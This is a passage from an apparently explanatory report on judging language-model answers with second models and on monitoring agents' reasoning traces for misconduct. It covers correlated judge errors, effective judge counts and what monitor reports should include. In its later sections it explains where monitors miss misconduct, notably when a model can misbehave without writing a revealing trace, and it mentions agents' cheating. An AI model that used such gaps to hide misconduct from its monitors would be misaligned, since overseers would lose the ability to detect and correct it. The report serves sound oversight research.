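The ratio for agreement is much higher because the judge seldom agrees with a wrong answer, whereas the model usually writes a coherent trace even when its answer is wrong.

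Disagreement is informative too. The judge would disagree with about 86 of the 855 right answers and 64 of the 80 wrong ones, so an answer with a coherent trace that the judge rejects is still right about 57% of the time. Someone would have to investigate about 150 cases to find the 64 mistakes, and the other 16 would pass both checks.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the judge is equally likely to agree with a wrong answer whether or not its trace is coherent. That may be false. A rash that looks exactly like shingles but isn't could lead the model to write a convincing trace and also mislead the judge. Developers should therefore measure how often the judge agrees with wrong answers that have coherent traces, instead of using its agreement with all wrong answers.

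### When the two judges share the same errors

If the second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model, its agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose it agrees with 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 91% to only 94%. If it agreed with 90% of wrong answers, its agreement would leave that chance at 91%.

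The 60% figure is realistic for some models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means one is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is. The figure might be lower for a diagnosis, because two wrong judges could make different mistakes, whereas with only two options they must agree.

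To show how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges, Hossain and colleagues calculate an effective number of judges from the real number n and the average error correlation r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten smaller judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models provide about as much as 1.4. Asking the same model repeatedly can help even less. In Yang and colleagues' study, asking a weak judge five times instead of once raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

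Choosing a judge from another model family should help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking worked best when the judge and the solver came from different families. Strong models were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company, so a judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

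A weaker judge can add more new information than another strong one, because it makes different mistakes. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that another language model's answer is external but not independent, because the same process can produce errors in both answers. Such an answer can still have value, but a laboratory test or a program's actual output is usually better evidence. Developers who use a second model should measure how often it agrees with wrong answers, using cases where they know the correct one.

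### What monitors should report

Developers should report a monitor's results separately for tasks that need a trace and tasks that don't, using the test without a trace to sort them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor catches 90% of misconduct on tasks that need a trace and 30% on tasks that don't. If half the misconduct occurs on each kind of task, the monitor catches 60% overall. If a better model can do more of the tasks without a trace, the overall figure may fall even though the monitor has not changed. Separate results would show that the drop came from the change in the mix of tasks.

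The report should also estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Screening programmes count cancers that appear in the years after a clear mammogram, but misconduct that a monitor misses may never be discovered. To estimate the number missed, developers can plant known cases or have people search a sample by hand. AISI tested one of its monitors against cheating that people had already identified. AISI describes the monitor's totals as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

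A monitor can score well on one measure and still miss cases. Andrade and colleagues found that judge models caught as few as half of agents' failures, even though one judge recognized more than 90% of successes. False alarms also matter, because investigators who receive too many may stop taking alarms seriously.

When a monitor is itself a model, Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how verdicts change when the options are swapped, how strongly the judges' errors correlate, and how many replies the scoring program could not read. In their own debate experiment, the program counted unreadable first replies as votes for option A and did not record how often this happened, so the researchers could not tell whether debate had improved the verdicts.

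Developers should also avoid counting several judges' votes on the same case as separate observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems looked statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each case once.

Finally, a clean trace on an easy task should not be reported as a finding of safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks and writes a clean trace 97% of the time when it behaves well. On tasks that need a trace, a clean one might accompany only 20% of misconduct, so seeing one would lower the chance of misconduct from 1% to about 0.2%. On easy tasks, where the model can misbehave without writing anything revealing, a clean trace might accompany 90% of misconduct, so seeing one would lower the chance only to about 0.9%.
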